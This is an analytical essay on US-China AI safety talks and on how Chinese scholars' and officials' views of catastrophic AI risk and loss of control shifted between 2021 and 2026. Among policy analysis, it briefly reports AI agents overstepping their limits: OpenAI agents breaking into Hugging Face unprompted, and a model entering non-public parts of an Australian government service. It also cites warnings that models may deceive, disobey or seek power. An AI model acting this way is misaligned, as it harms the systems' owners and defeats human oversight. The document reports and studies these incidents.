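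Amodei's published terms match neither offer, because he would keep the export controls and limit the slowdown to protect the American lead. The second offer would therefore also test him and his American supporters, since it asks them to give up the lead in return for time. Chinese scholars would probably answer more frankly in private than in the Global Times. A scholar in China risks little by publicly calling Anthropic greedy, but may hesitate to say publicly that American inspectors should enter Chinese data centers.

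## Whether China and the United States can manage the danger while competing

Rival governments can cooperate on AI safety without slowing AI development or admitting each other's inspectors. They could warn each other about accidents, compare methods of testing models, or agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while still competing in everything else. Several prominent Chinese policy scholars favor this kind of cooperation.

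Official cooperation between China and the United States was limited. Chinese and American officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026. Scholars kept meeting in Track 2 dialogues, which bring together academics and former officials rather than government negotiators.

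At a panel before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying of Tsinghua said that worsening relations between China and the United States were making it harder for them to manage AI's risks together. A year later, at the Munich Security Conference, she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Zhao Hai, director of an international politics program at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their official talks. Participants in unofficial (Track 2) talks can work out what a safety test should measure, but they can't commit their governments to telling each other when a model fails it.

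### What the May 2026 proposals contain

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and agreed with Xi Jinping to start an official dialogue on AI. That week, three scholars and the security think tank CICIR published proposals, which Concordia AI summarizes in its newsletter.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security studies center makes the most modest proposal. She calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends that the two countries cooperate on narrow topics where their interests overlap. They would compare safety evaluation methods, rehearse AI emergencies together or in parallel, discuss terminology and tell each other about incidents.

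Xiao worries especially about misunderstandings. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she writes that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Such confusion could be dangerous even without superintelligence or malice. If an American company's agent escaped and disabled a Chinese port's computers, for example, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether Washington had ordered it.

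Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and he wants China and the United States to turn it into detailed rules. Writing the rules is probably harder, because a government can keep a person in charge of the order to fire and still let software decide which radar signals that person sees. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines for its use. For example, they might require an analyst to check the raw data before an AI-generated warning of an attack reaches a president.

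Sun also wants the two countries to assess cross-border risks, such as terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan is more concerned with the terms of cooperation. She argues that when each country seeks security through technological advantage, both may become less secure unless they adopt common guardrails. She proposes three principles:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would share information about incidents and testing methods. China would not accept rules or reviews that the United States had designed alone.
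- **Bounded scope.** Talks would cover serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. Neither side would use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
- **Openness.** A few technological powers would not form a closed club, and the Global South would take part.

The second principle is hard to apply because an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws is both an open-source product, which Cai wants to protect, and a possible aid to cyberattacks, which she wants the two countries to discuss.

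CICIR's researchers warn that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They cite the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and give Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast capabilities are advancing.

Xiao added detail in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026). She considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising subject for early cooperation. She suggests that the two governments could identify types of critical infrastructure that need protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She also proposes regular meetings of a technical working group on malfunctions. She thinks AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the easiest subject because they are the least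 politically sensitive. She is probably right, but a quick agreement on children's chatbots would be weak evidence that the two countries could manage an AI system that nobody controls.

### Whether two countries should lead

CICIR's researchers argue that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world toward effective AI governance. This is in tension with Cai's third principle and with China's official support for making rules through the United Nations. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to remain the main channel but was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

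Some Chinese analysts worry that a "G2" arrangement would damage China's standing as a representative of developing countries, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter essay by a participant in Track 2 talks. Sun's nuclear proposal might avoid this problem, because the two countries would first reach an understanding and then bring it to other nuclear powers and the UN.

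CICIR's claim is strongest for the development of frontier models, because most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese. It is weaker for accidents, whose victims may live anywhere. A warning system between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records were accessed.

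### Whether export controls have to ease first

Geopolitechs reports that Chinese officials were already objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry at the Geneva talks, while American officials raised the misuse of AI, particularly by China. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although the ministry's arms control department handles global AI negotiations. The author concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, and called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue."

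According to the account, most Chinese experts also cared more about China's right to develop AI, and about how far American sanctions would go, than about existential risk. The account describes several months of meetings between experts, not the delegates in Geneva, and its author did not count opinions. "Existential risk" there meant only the use of AI to control or make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The passage is therefore useful evidence of what Chinese participants wanted to discuss in 2024, but little evidence of whether they thought AI could escape human control.

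By May 2026 the objections had become more detailed. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while the United States tightens limits on chips. Some believe the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. This suspicion is hard to disprove because anyone who holds it will see both offers and threats as hostile.

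Obstacles would remain even if export controls were loosened. Some Chinese experts fear that American testers would use joint evaluations to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, particularly if the testers could examine a model's trained parameters and code. But the two countries would struggle to enforce promises that nobody could check. Many Chinese experts also doubt that the United States would keep a promise if Congress opposed it or a new president took office.

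Few named scholars insist that the controls be lifted first, and none of the four May proposals does so in Concordia AI's summaries. Xiao makes the smaller request that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks. She also criticizes her government for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left the Americans to shape much of the discussion.

Some kinds of cooperation require more trust than others. A government needs little trust to warn a rival about an escaped AI agent, because avoiding retaliation is reason enough. Exchanging test methods takes a little more, because a good test for a dangerous ability may also help engineers build it. Letting a rival examine a company's most advanced model takes a great deal, and China seems unlikely to agree to that while the United States is trying to slow China's AI industry. The controls are therefore a serious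 obstacle to such inspections, but a much smaller one to the cooperation Xiao recommends.

Sheehan (2026) separates the two subjects further in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists would still meet to share warnings and testing practices, and to learn how serious the other side considers a risk. He argues that if one side has no idea how the other tests its models, it will assume the worst and race harder.

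When sharing safety research would also make a rival's AI more capable, Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. Such percentages would be very hard to measure, but negotiators could still use the principle to sort topics.

Sheehan firmly rejects a proposal by Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan argues that safety work requires sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would walk away from the talks.

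This is a good argument against offering China incentives to write safety rules it doesn't believe in. It is less convincing for measures that outsiders can check, such as delaying the release of a particular open-weight model, because China's motive matters less there. Sheehan's plan also does little to slow the race, and he acknowledges that it might not be enough.

### What experienced negotiators expect

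A survey that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in September 2026 suggests that people who have negotiated with China are more pessimistic than people who work on AI safety. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked both groups to assess 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that talks would lead to meaningful progress) and on value (its importance for reducing serious risks).

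The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. They thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group, six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety, was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable.

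Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- whether current or upcoming models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

These results fit Xiao's and Sun's proposals well. But Kimmel found all 13 participants through professional contacts and referrals, and in a group of seven, a two-point change in one person's rating moves the average by almost 0.3. The survey also can't show what Chinese scholars think is feasible, because the first group was entirely American and Kimmel doesn't give the nationalities of the second.

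The former officials have reasons for their pessimism. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but neither trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. Kimmel adds that both governments may want talks that change nothing, because holding talks makes a government look responsible.

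### From Beijing to Shenzhen

From the beginning, the two governments described the aims of the new dialogue differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more.

Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but the first took place only in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Their seniority helps if they want to reach an agreement. But they also negotiate over tariffs and investment, so this setting makes it harder to follow Sheehan's recommendation to keep safety separate from economic bargaining.

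Xi visited Washington later that week. Before the visit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The leaders nevertheless agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

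*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese write "AI". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American text is not an agreement about superintelligence in the sense that Zeng Yi and other scientists use the word.

In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These methods are close to what Xiao and Cai had requested in May, but China's public summary did not list them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither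 government had explained who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power grid, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send an alert after 90% of accidents, and a false alert after 30% of attacks to disguise them. An alert would lower their estimate of the chance that the damage was an attack from 50% to 25%, but silence would raise it to 87.5%.

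Now suppose that Washington uses a higher reporting threshold than Beijing realizes and reports only half of all accidents. After an unreported accident, Beijing would wrongly conclude that an attack was very likely. In those cases, having the channel would be worse than having none.

Even with a channel in place, the other side may not answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and developing a fuller system later. She points out that governments have the authority to act in a crisis but much of the expertise is in companies and universities, so the contacts would need quick access to engineers.

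Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19, even though Washington had announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier. Xiao had warned against exactly this timing. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

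Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement. Xinhua's account mentions no agreement on guardrails, so it is safer to treat the remark as Trump's description of a conversation. The same day, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI.

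### Results that would support each side

The Shenzhen meeting counts against the strongest version of the Chinese objection, that the two sides cannot talk about AI safety while export controls tighten. It doesn't show that talks under those conditions can make anyone safer, because the leaders announced no new safety measure. Xi also had other reasons to meet. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and China was hosting the regional summit where he and Trump met.

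Later events could be more informative, though each would have more than one possible explanation.

| Possible result | Position it would support | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides exchange useful test methods soon after new chip restrictions | Narrow cooperation can work alongside export controls | China is protecting a trade deal |
| China suspends the AI talks after new chip restrictions | Controls must ease first | A dispute over Taiwan or another subject is the real cause |
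| China tightens its safety rules only after Washington loosens controls | Trading chips for safety can work | China had planned the rules anyway |
| One side reports a serious accident and the other does not retaliate | Xiao's case for incident channels | The accident was too small to cause a crisis |
| Britain, France and Russia accept the 2024 nuclear understanding | Sun's plan to extend it | They already keep humans in control, so it costs them little |
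| Other countries adopt safety standards that the two powers wrote alone | CICIR's claim about leadership | They depend on American or Chinese AI and have no real choice |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Another statement about human control would do little to settle the disagreement, since both leaders can make one without changing anything. A published list of incidents that require an alert would be much better evidence of cooperation, because each government could then tell when the other had failed to send an alert.

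## How positions moved from 2023 through DeepSeek and the change in US policy

When Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, the idea had already been in Chinese policy documents for five years. A science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan included it in ethical norms in September 2021. Sheehan notes that the norms were soft law from one ministry and did not necessarily express the leadership's view. By November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, had published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

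Public warnings can become more common without more people being worried. Suppose that 30 of 100 policy scholars fear a loss of control over AI, but only three of them say so in print. If officials then adopt the same language and 12 of the 30 become willing to speak, readers see four times as many warnings, although nobody has changed their mind. The best way to tell whether scholars have become more worried or just more willing to speak is to compare what the same person said at different times, but few scholars have published enough on the subject to allow it.

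### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that concern about extreme risks had surfaced among elite Chinese scientists around 2020 and was gaining some traction in top policy circles by 2024. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 sped this up. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which made human control of AI an official principle. A few weeks later a vice minister of science attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China signed a declaration on frontier risks.

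Sheehan did not treat the signature as proof of concern. The declaration placed no new requirements on China, and Chinese officials had often worried about being shut out of international rule-making, so they had reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the danger.

Experts disagreed about urgency at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted researchers to shift urgently toward safety, while Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a distant possibility. Gao's view is compatible with the 2021 paper he co-authored, which called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, because a disaster can be likely eventually and still be far away.

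The same month, Party leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the main policy document of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. Because the phrase appeared near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It was unclear which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while a People's Daily article called for research to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

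At least five policy scholars had publicly raised the subject of AI catastrophe by the end of 2024, before DeepSeek's success and Donald Trump's return to office. Xue, Fu Ying and Gao Qiqi had signed warnings about catastrophe, and Yao Xu and Zhang Ao had written about human extinction. But scholars and advisers often repeated an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan judged that China's leaders feared falling behind the United States at least as much as they feared AI itself.

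### DeepSeek and the effect of confidence

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and let anyone download it. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Singer and colleagues write that China then relied more heavily on AI for economic growth, while its discussion of catastrophic risks became more concrete.

Greater confidence in China's AI could explain both changes. A scholar who fears that China is losing the AI race has good reason to suspect that a warning about AI is meant to keep China behind. China's success weakens that suspicion, and it also means that China has powerful systems of its own that could go wrong.

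Some later statements fit this explanation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Asia Society, an American organization, includes an essay by Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance. She argues that the Chinese leadership's emphasis on openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. Guancha.cn's introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan, claims that Chinese models have brought American political and technology circles close to panic. This is evidence of a confident mood in the Chinese media, not of Cai's own opinion.

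Confidence could just as easily lead people to think about markets. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University wrote in 2025 that AI would disrupt human civilization at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. In response, he proposed a strategy for spreading Chinese AI around the world.

Fear of falling behind also persisted after DeepSeek's success. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui (2026), the president of CAICT, opened an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape"), by describing faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. A month later Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), complained that China still depended on others for advanced training chips and was better at following than at inventing. *Red Flag Manuscripts*, another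 Party journal, had invited Yang and two other experts to write.

Several important steps came too early for DeepSeek's success to have caused them. The first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024, with what Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* calls "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that December.

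DeepSeek's effect is easier to see in how officials treat open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, link the spread of these models to the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their dangers, which appeared in the 2025 framework. The drafters warned that criminals could more easily train malicious models and that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it, but they proposed only to assess such flaws more carefully. DeepSeek's success had made misuse harder to ignore, but this is weak evidence about whether anyone had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

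### The Paris summit and the American turn

The United States changed its approach at about the same time. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance played down safety, and the US government later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the researchers who wrote the Singer paper, contrasts American skepticism about global governance with the Chinese leadership's continued support for it.

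The change in US policy left a diplomatic role that China could fill. In July 2025 Li Qiang announced government support for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later, none of them a major Western democracy. Chinese scholars who spoke about shared dangers were now helping their country look responsible.

But China started competing for this role before the Americans gave it up. Xi's initiative and the Bletchley declaration both date from 2023. When China had the world's attention, it mostly offered access to AI. Its new proposal at the UN in September 2025 was a vague plan to help other countries spread AI through their economies. The second safety framework came out the same month at a cybersecurity event in China. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, which is evidence against the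 idea that talk of extreme risk was meant only for foreigners.

The change in US policy also made cooperation harder. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a center of Chinese safety discussions, on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from supplying the academy with technology. AI Frontiers predicts that the listing will discourage even permitted scientific contact.

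A more important effect for Chinese scholars may have been that warnings became safer to publish, even if their views of the technology had not changed. While Americans were issuing most of the warnings, a Chinese scholar who agreed with them could seem to be siding with the US government. Once the US government had put competition first, the same scholar could criticize it by taking the danger seriously, as Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue did in 2025.

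### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese experts launched the association at an event alongside the Paris summit. They had been working toward a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes since the Bletchley meeting in 2023, so the change in US policy cannot have been the original reason for creating the association.

Sheehan wrote in 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance. Creating a single new agency would have required the government to choose one of them. The organizers instead formed a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it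 may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The association's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its founders called for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government supports the association, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

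The association has little power to act on those risks. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself does not. Party leaders had asked for an oversight system in 2024, but the result was mostly a forum for discussion. When companies renewed their safety commitments under the association's name in July 2025, DeepSeek was not among them.

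In the Asia Society collection, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that by 2026 it was a mistake to keep looking for one central Chinese institute. In his view, the Shanghai laboratory is building the tests, while groups in Beijing define the risks to test for. He concedes that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors.

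The association shows that people who feared catastrophe had gained official standing, but not that there were more of them. Its leaders include Fu, Xue, Yao and Zeng Yi, who had all signed warnings by early 2024.

### Mythos and the escaped agents

The hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was more direct evidence of danger, and it alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) says Mythos upset everyone's assumptions about frontier AI and put safety back on the agenda between the two countries.

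That month, researchers at the security think tank CICIR cited Mythos when they warned about loss of control, a danger that CICIR's December 2024 essay had left out. But Li Yan of CICIR had already raised the danger in late 2025, so Mythos probably strengthened a concern that was already growing there.

Mythos is also ambiguous evidence, because a model that its American owner controls and that can break into Chinese power stations is a reason to fear the United States, and perhaps to build something similar. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, cited Mythos in roughly this way in September.

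The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were better evidence of a loss of control because nobody had told them to attack it. A commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"), compares the agents to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong adds that checking that each of a system's sentences is harmless is not enough, because a capable system pursuing one goal with enough tools may combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined.

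Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI completely escaping control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks people project their own behavior onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number of people who consider the risk real. New evidence had changed the assessment of the danger, but the politics remained much the same. Zhong blames the incident on America's market-led approach and insists that the answer is not to refuse to develop AI.

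Other authors in Party journals remained unconvinced. In June, after Mythos but before the break-in, Yang Jianlei called panic about machines replacing people a "fog" that could lead to strategic mistakes, and argued that AI has no will of its own and remains a tool of production. In Zhong's account, however, the OpenAI agents caused trouble while pursuing a goal that people had given them, which partly answers Yang's argument about will.

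### How the official wording changed

The table lists the main official and Party texts. Their wording became more specific over time, but only some of them express a decision by the leadership. None requires a company to stop training a dangerous model.

| Date | Text | What its authors wrote or said about control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms of the science ministry's committee | AI should always be under human control | Soft law |
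| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control | Diplomatic principles |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | China needs oversight to ensure AI safety | Party policy |
| September 2024 | First safety framework | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Second safety framework | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first | Guidance |
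| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI has intrinsic and derivative risks and should stay under human control | Leader's speech |
| September 2026 | Third safety framework | Models may disobey and deceive, and AI is speeding up its own improvement | Guidance |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival | Party journal |

In 2024 the framework's drafters said they could not rule out loss of control. The Straits Times reports that the 2025 version also made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. The drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a wider shift from a fixed list of risks to managing an AI system throughout its life.

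Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework. He wrote that it brought existential risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behavior, into policy. Geopolitechs was more skeptical, observing in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that academics were debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have little influence on actual policy. Both accounts could be right, since experts from universities and companies helped write the framework, but it is not binding.

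The speech was Xi's first to the World AI Conference, and Triolo called its reference to safety "groundbreaking". A leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

Xi also asked four questions. The first was how humans should get along with machines that have begun to think. The questions gave scholars an officially approved subject. The overseas edition of People's Daily soon started a series of expert answers with *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026) ("When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?"). For this article, the newspaper interviewed an AI professor and the head of an industry research institute in Guangdong, but no policy scholar. The institute head, Li Dehao, noted that some businesses now give AI lasting goals, such as continually earning revenue, which is one of the conditions that worry people who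 fear a loss of control.

Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, took the boldest position. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of the age about AI development"), published in a Party journal in August, Tang (2026) writes that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain. He asks whether people can keep their place as rulers of the world.

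Tang finds some comfort in human intuition, morality, emotion and taste, but he does not guarantee that these will remain exclusively human. He expects AI to reflect the deception, plunder and war in the human world it learns from. Until people treat one another better, he writes, their relationship with AI will be complicated and dangerous. Zeng made a similar argument to the UN Security Council in 2023, when it was much less common in China.

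Tang's essay is good evidence that a senior international-relations scholar could write in a Party publication about humans losing their dominance. It is weaker evidence that Tang had become more worried, because he was responding to Xi's question and may have been expressing an old concern.

The debate began before Xi's speech. In June 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan published their report on superintelligence, which lists participants from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a state standards institute. Two days before the conference, *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool for people"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026).

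### The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026

On November 16, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published the article on an intelligence explosion. It warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, a blogger who follows Chinese AI reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

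The blogger also cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The translation matters less here because the passage describes the threat to survival separately.

The date was probably less significant than it looks, because *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and its mid-November issue was due whether or not there was a summit.

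On the same day, *Qiushi* also published an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026), *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the age of AI, mental abilities are more precious"). Zhou sees no clear sign that AI will become conscious. He calls it a machine that runs on data, computing power and algorithms supplied by people, not a new species. He thinks machine learning cannot make revolutionary discoveries because it accepts the prevailing view. He writes that an AI in Galileo's time would have insisted that the sun goes around the earth and found Galileo guilty.

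Zhou's argument does not rule out a loss of control, because people could lose control of an AI that had neither consciousness nor genius. But his essay shows that the journal had not imposed a single line. Scholars could now cite *Qiushi* to support either fear of superintelligence or the view that AI is a tool.

### The same people before and after

Already prominent policy scholars changed their positions less than official language changed. Xue and Fu signed the Beijing statement in March 2024 and, with Gao Qiqi, the Shanghai statement in July 2025. The later statement locates the danger in existing systems rather than in the future, which suggests more urgency, though the three did not write it alone. The Shanghai statement came a year before Xi's speech, so they were not following his lead.

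Cai Cuihong became more specific about the risks. In 2025 she described controllable risk as a condition for cooperation. Her May 2026 proposal for talks with the United States named particular dangers, including loss of control. Either new evidence or the approaching talks could explain the change.

Yao Xu seems to have moved in the other direction, from writing about human extinction in 2024 to writing about helping developing countries build AI. But the later work was a report by his center on a subject the government was promoting, so it does not show that he had stopped worrying about extinction.

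Among computer scientists, Zeng's view of the danger changed the least. In March 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause. His request in January 2026 was milder, but it appeared in an interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. In the Chinese text, he asked only that developers slow down slightly and build a solid foundation for safety, because haste could lead humanity into irreversible danger.

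That July, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction "has always existed", according to Guancha.cn. By then, the evidence he could cite and the audience willing to listen had changed.

None of these people clearly became less worried. The strongest evidence that concern grew comes from institutions such as CICIR and from the experts who revised the safety framework. Well-known scholars seem mostly to have gained a wider audience for views they already held.

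### Whether Chinese and Western views are converging

In 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about catastrophic AI risk. In 2025 Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, described the December 2024 safety commitments as a surprising consensus between leading developers in China and abroad. Jack Clark of Anthropic went further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

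Alex Colville of the China Media Project disputed this in July 2025. Colville found that 10 of the 17 companies behind the commitments had also contributed to the government's safety standards for generative AI, which put political content first. The standards require companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Sample questions from a body involved in the drafting treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programs, two gave template answers praising the government.

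Colville's evidence shows convincingly that a Chinese company can mean censorship when it promises safety, but the company may also mean other things, since a developer can test a model for both forbidden opinions and dangerous chemical knowledge. Sheehan and Singer agreed with much of Colville's view in October 2025, writing that control of political content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules and would probably keep its priority. They differ from Colville mostly over whether the newer concerns are real and might eventually affect regulation.

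The Asia Society collection contains the same disagreement. Contributor Alvin Graylin reported from Shanghai in 2026 that regulators still focused on information security and that proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction". He thought cooperation against criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a better chance. But Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a major evolution in Chinese thinking.

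Graylin and Triolo seem to have looked at different groups. Graylin relied largely on AI laboratories and people close to the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on researchers who evaluate models. Graylin takes the danger seriously enough to have signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which makes his account credible evidence that concern among experts had not spread far into companies.

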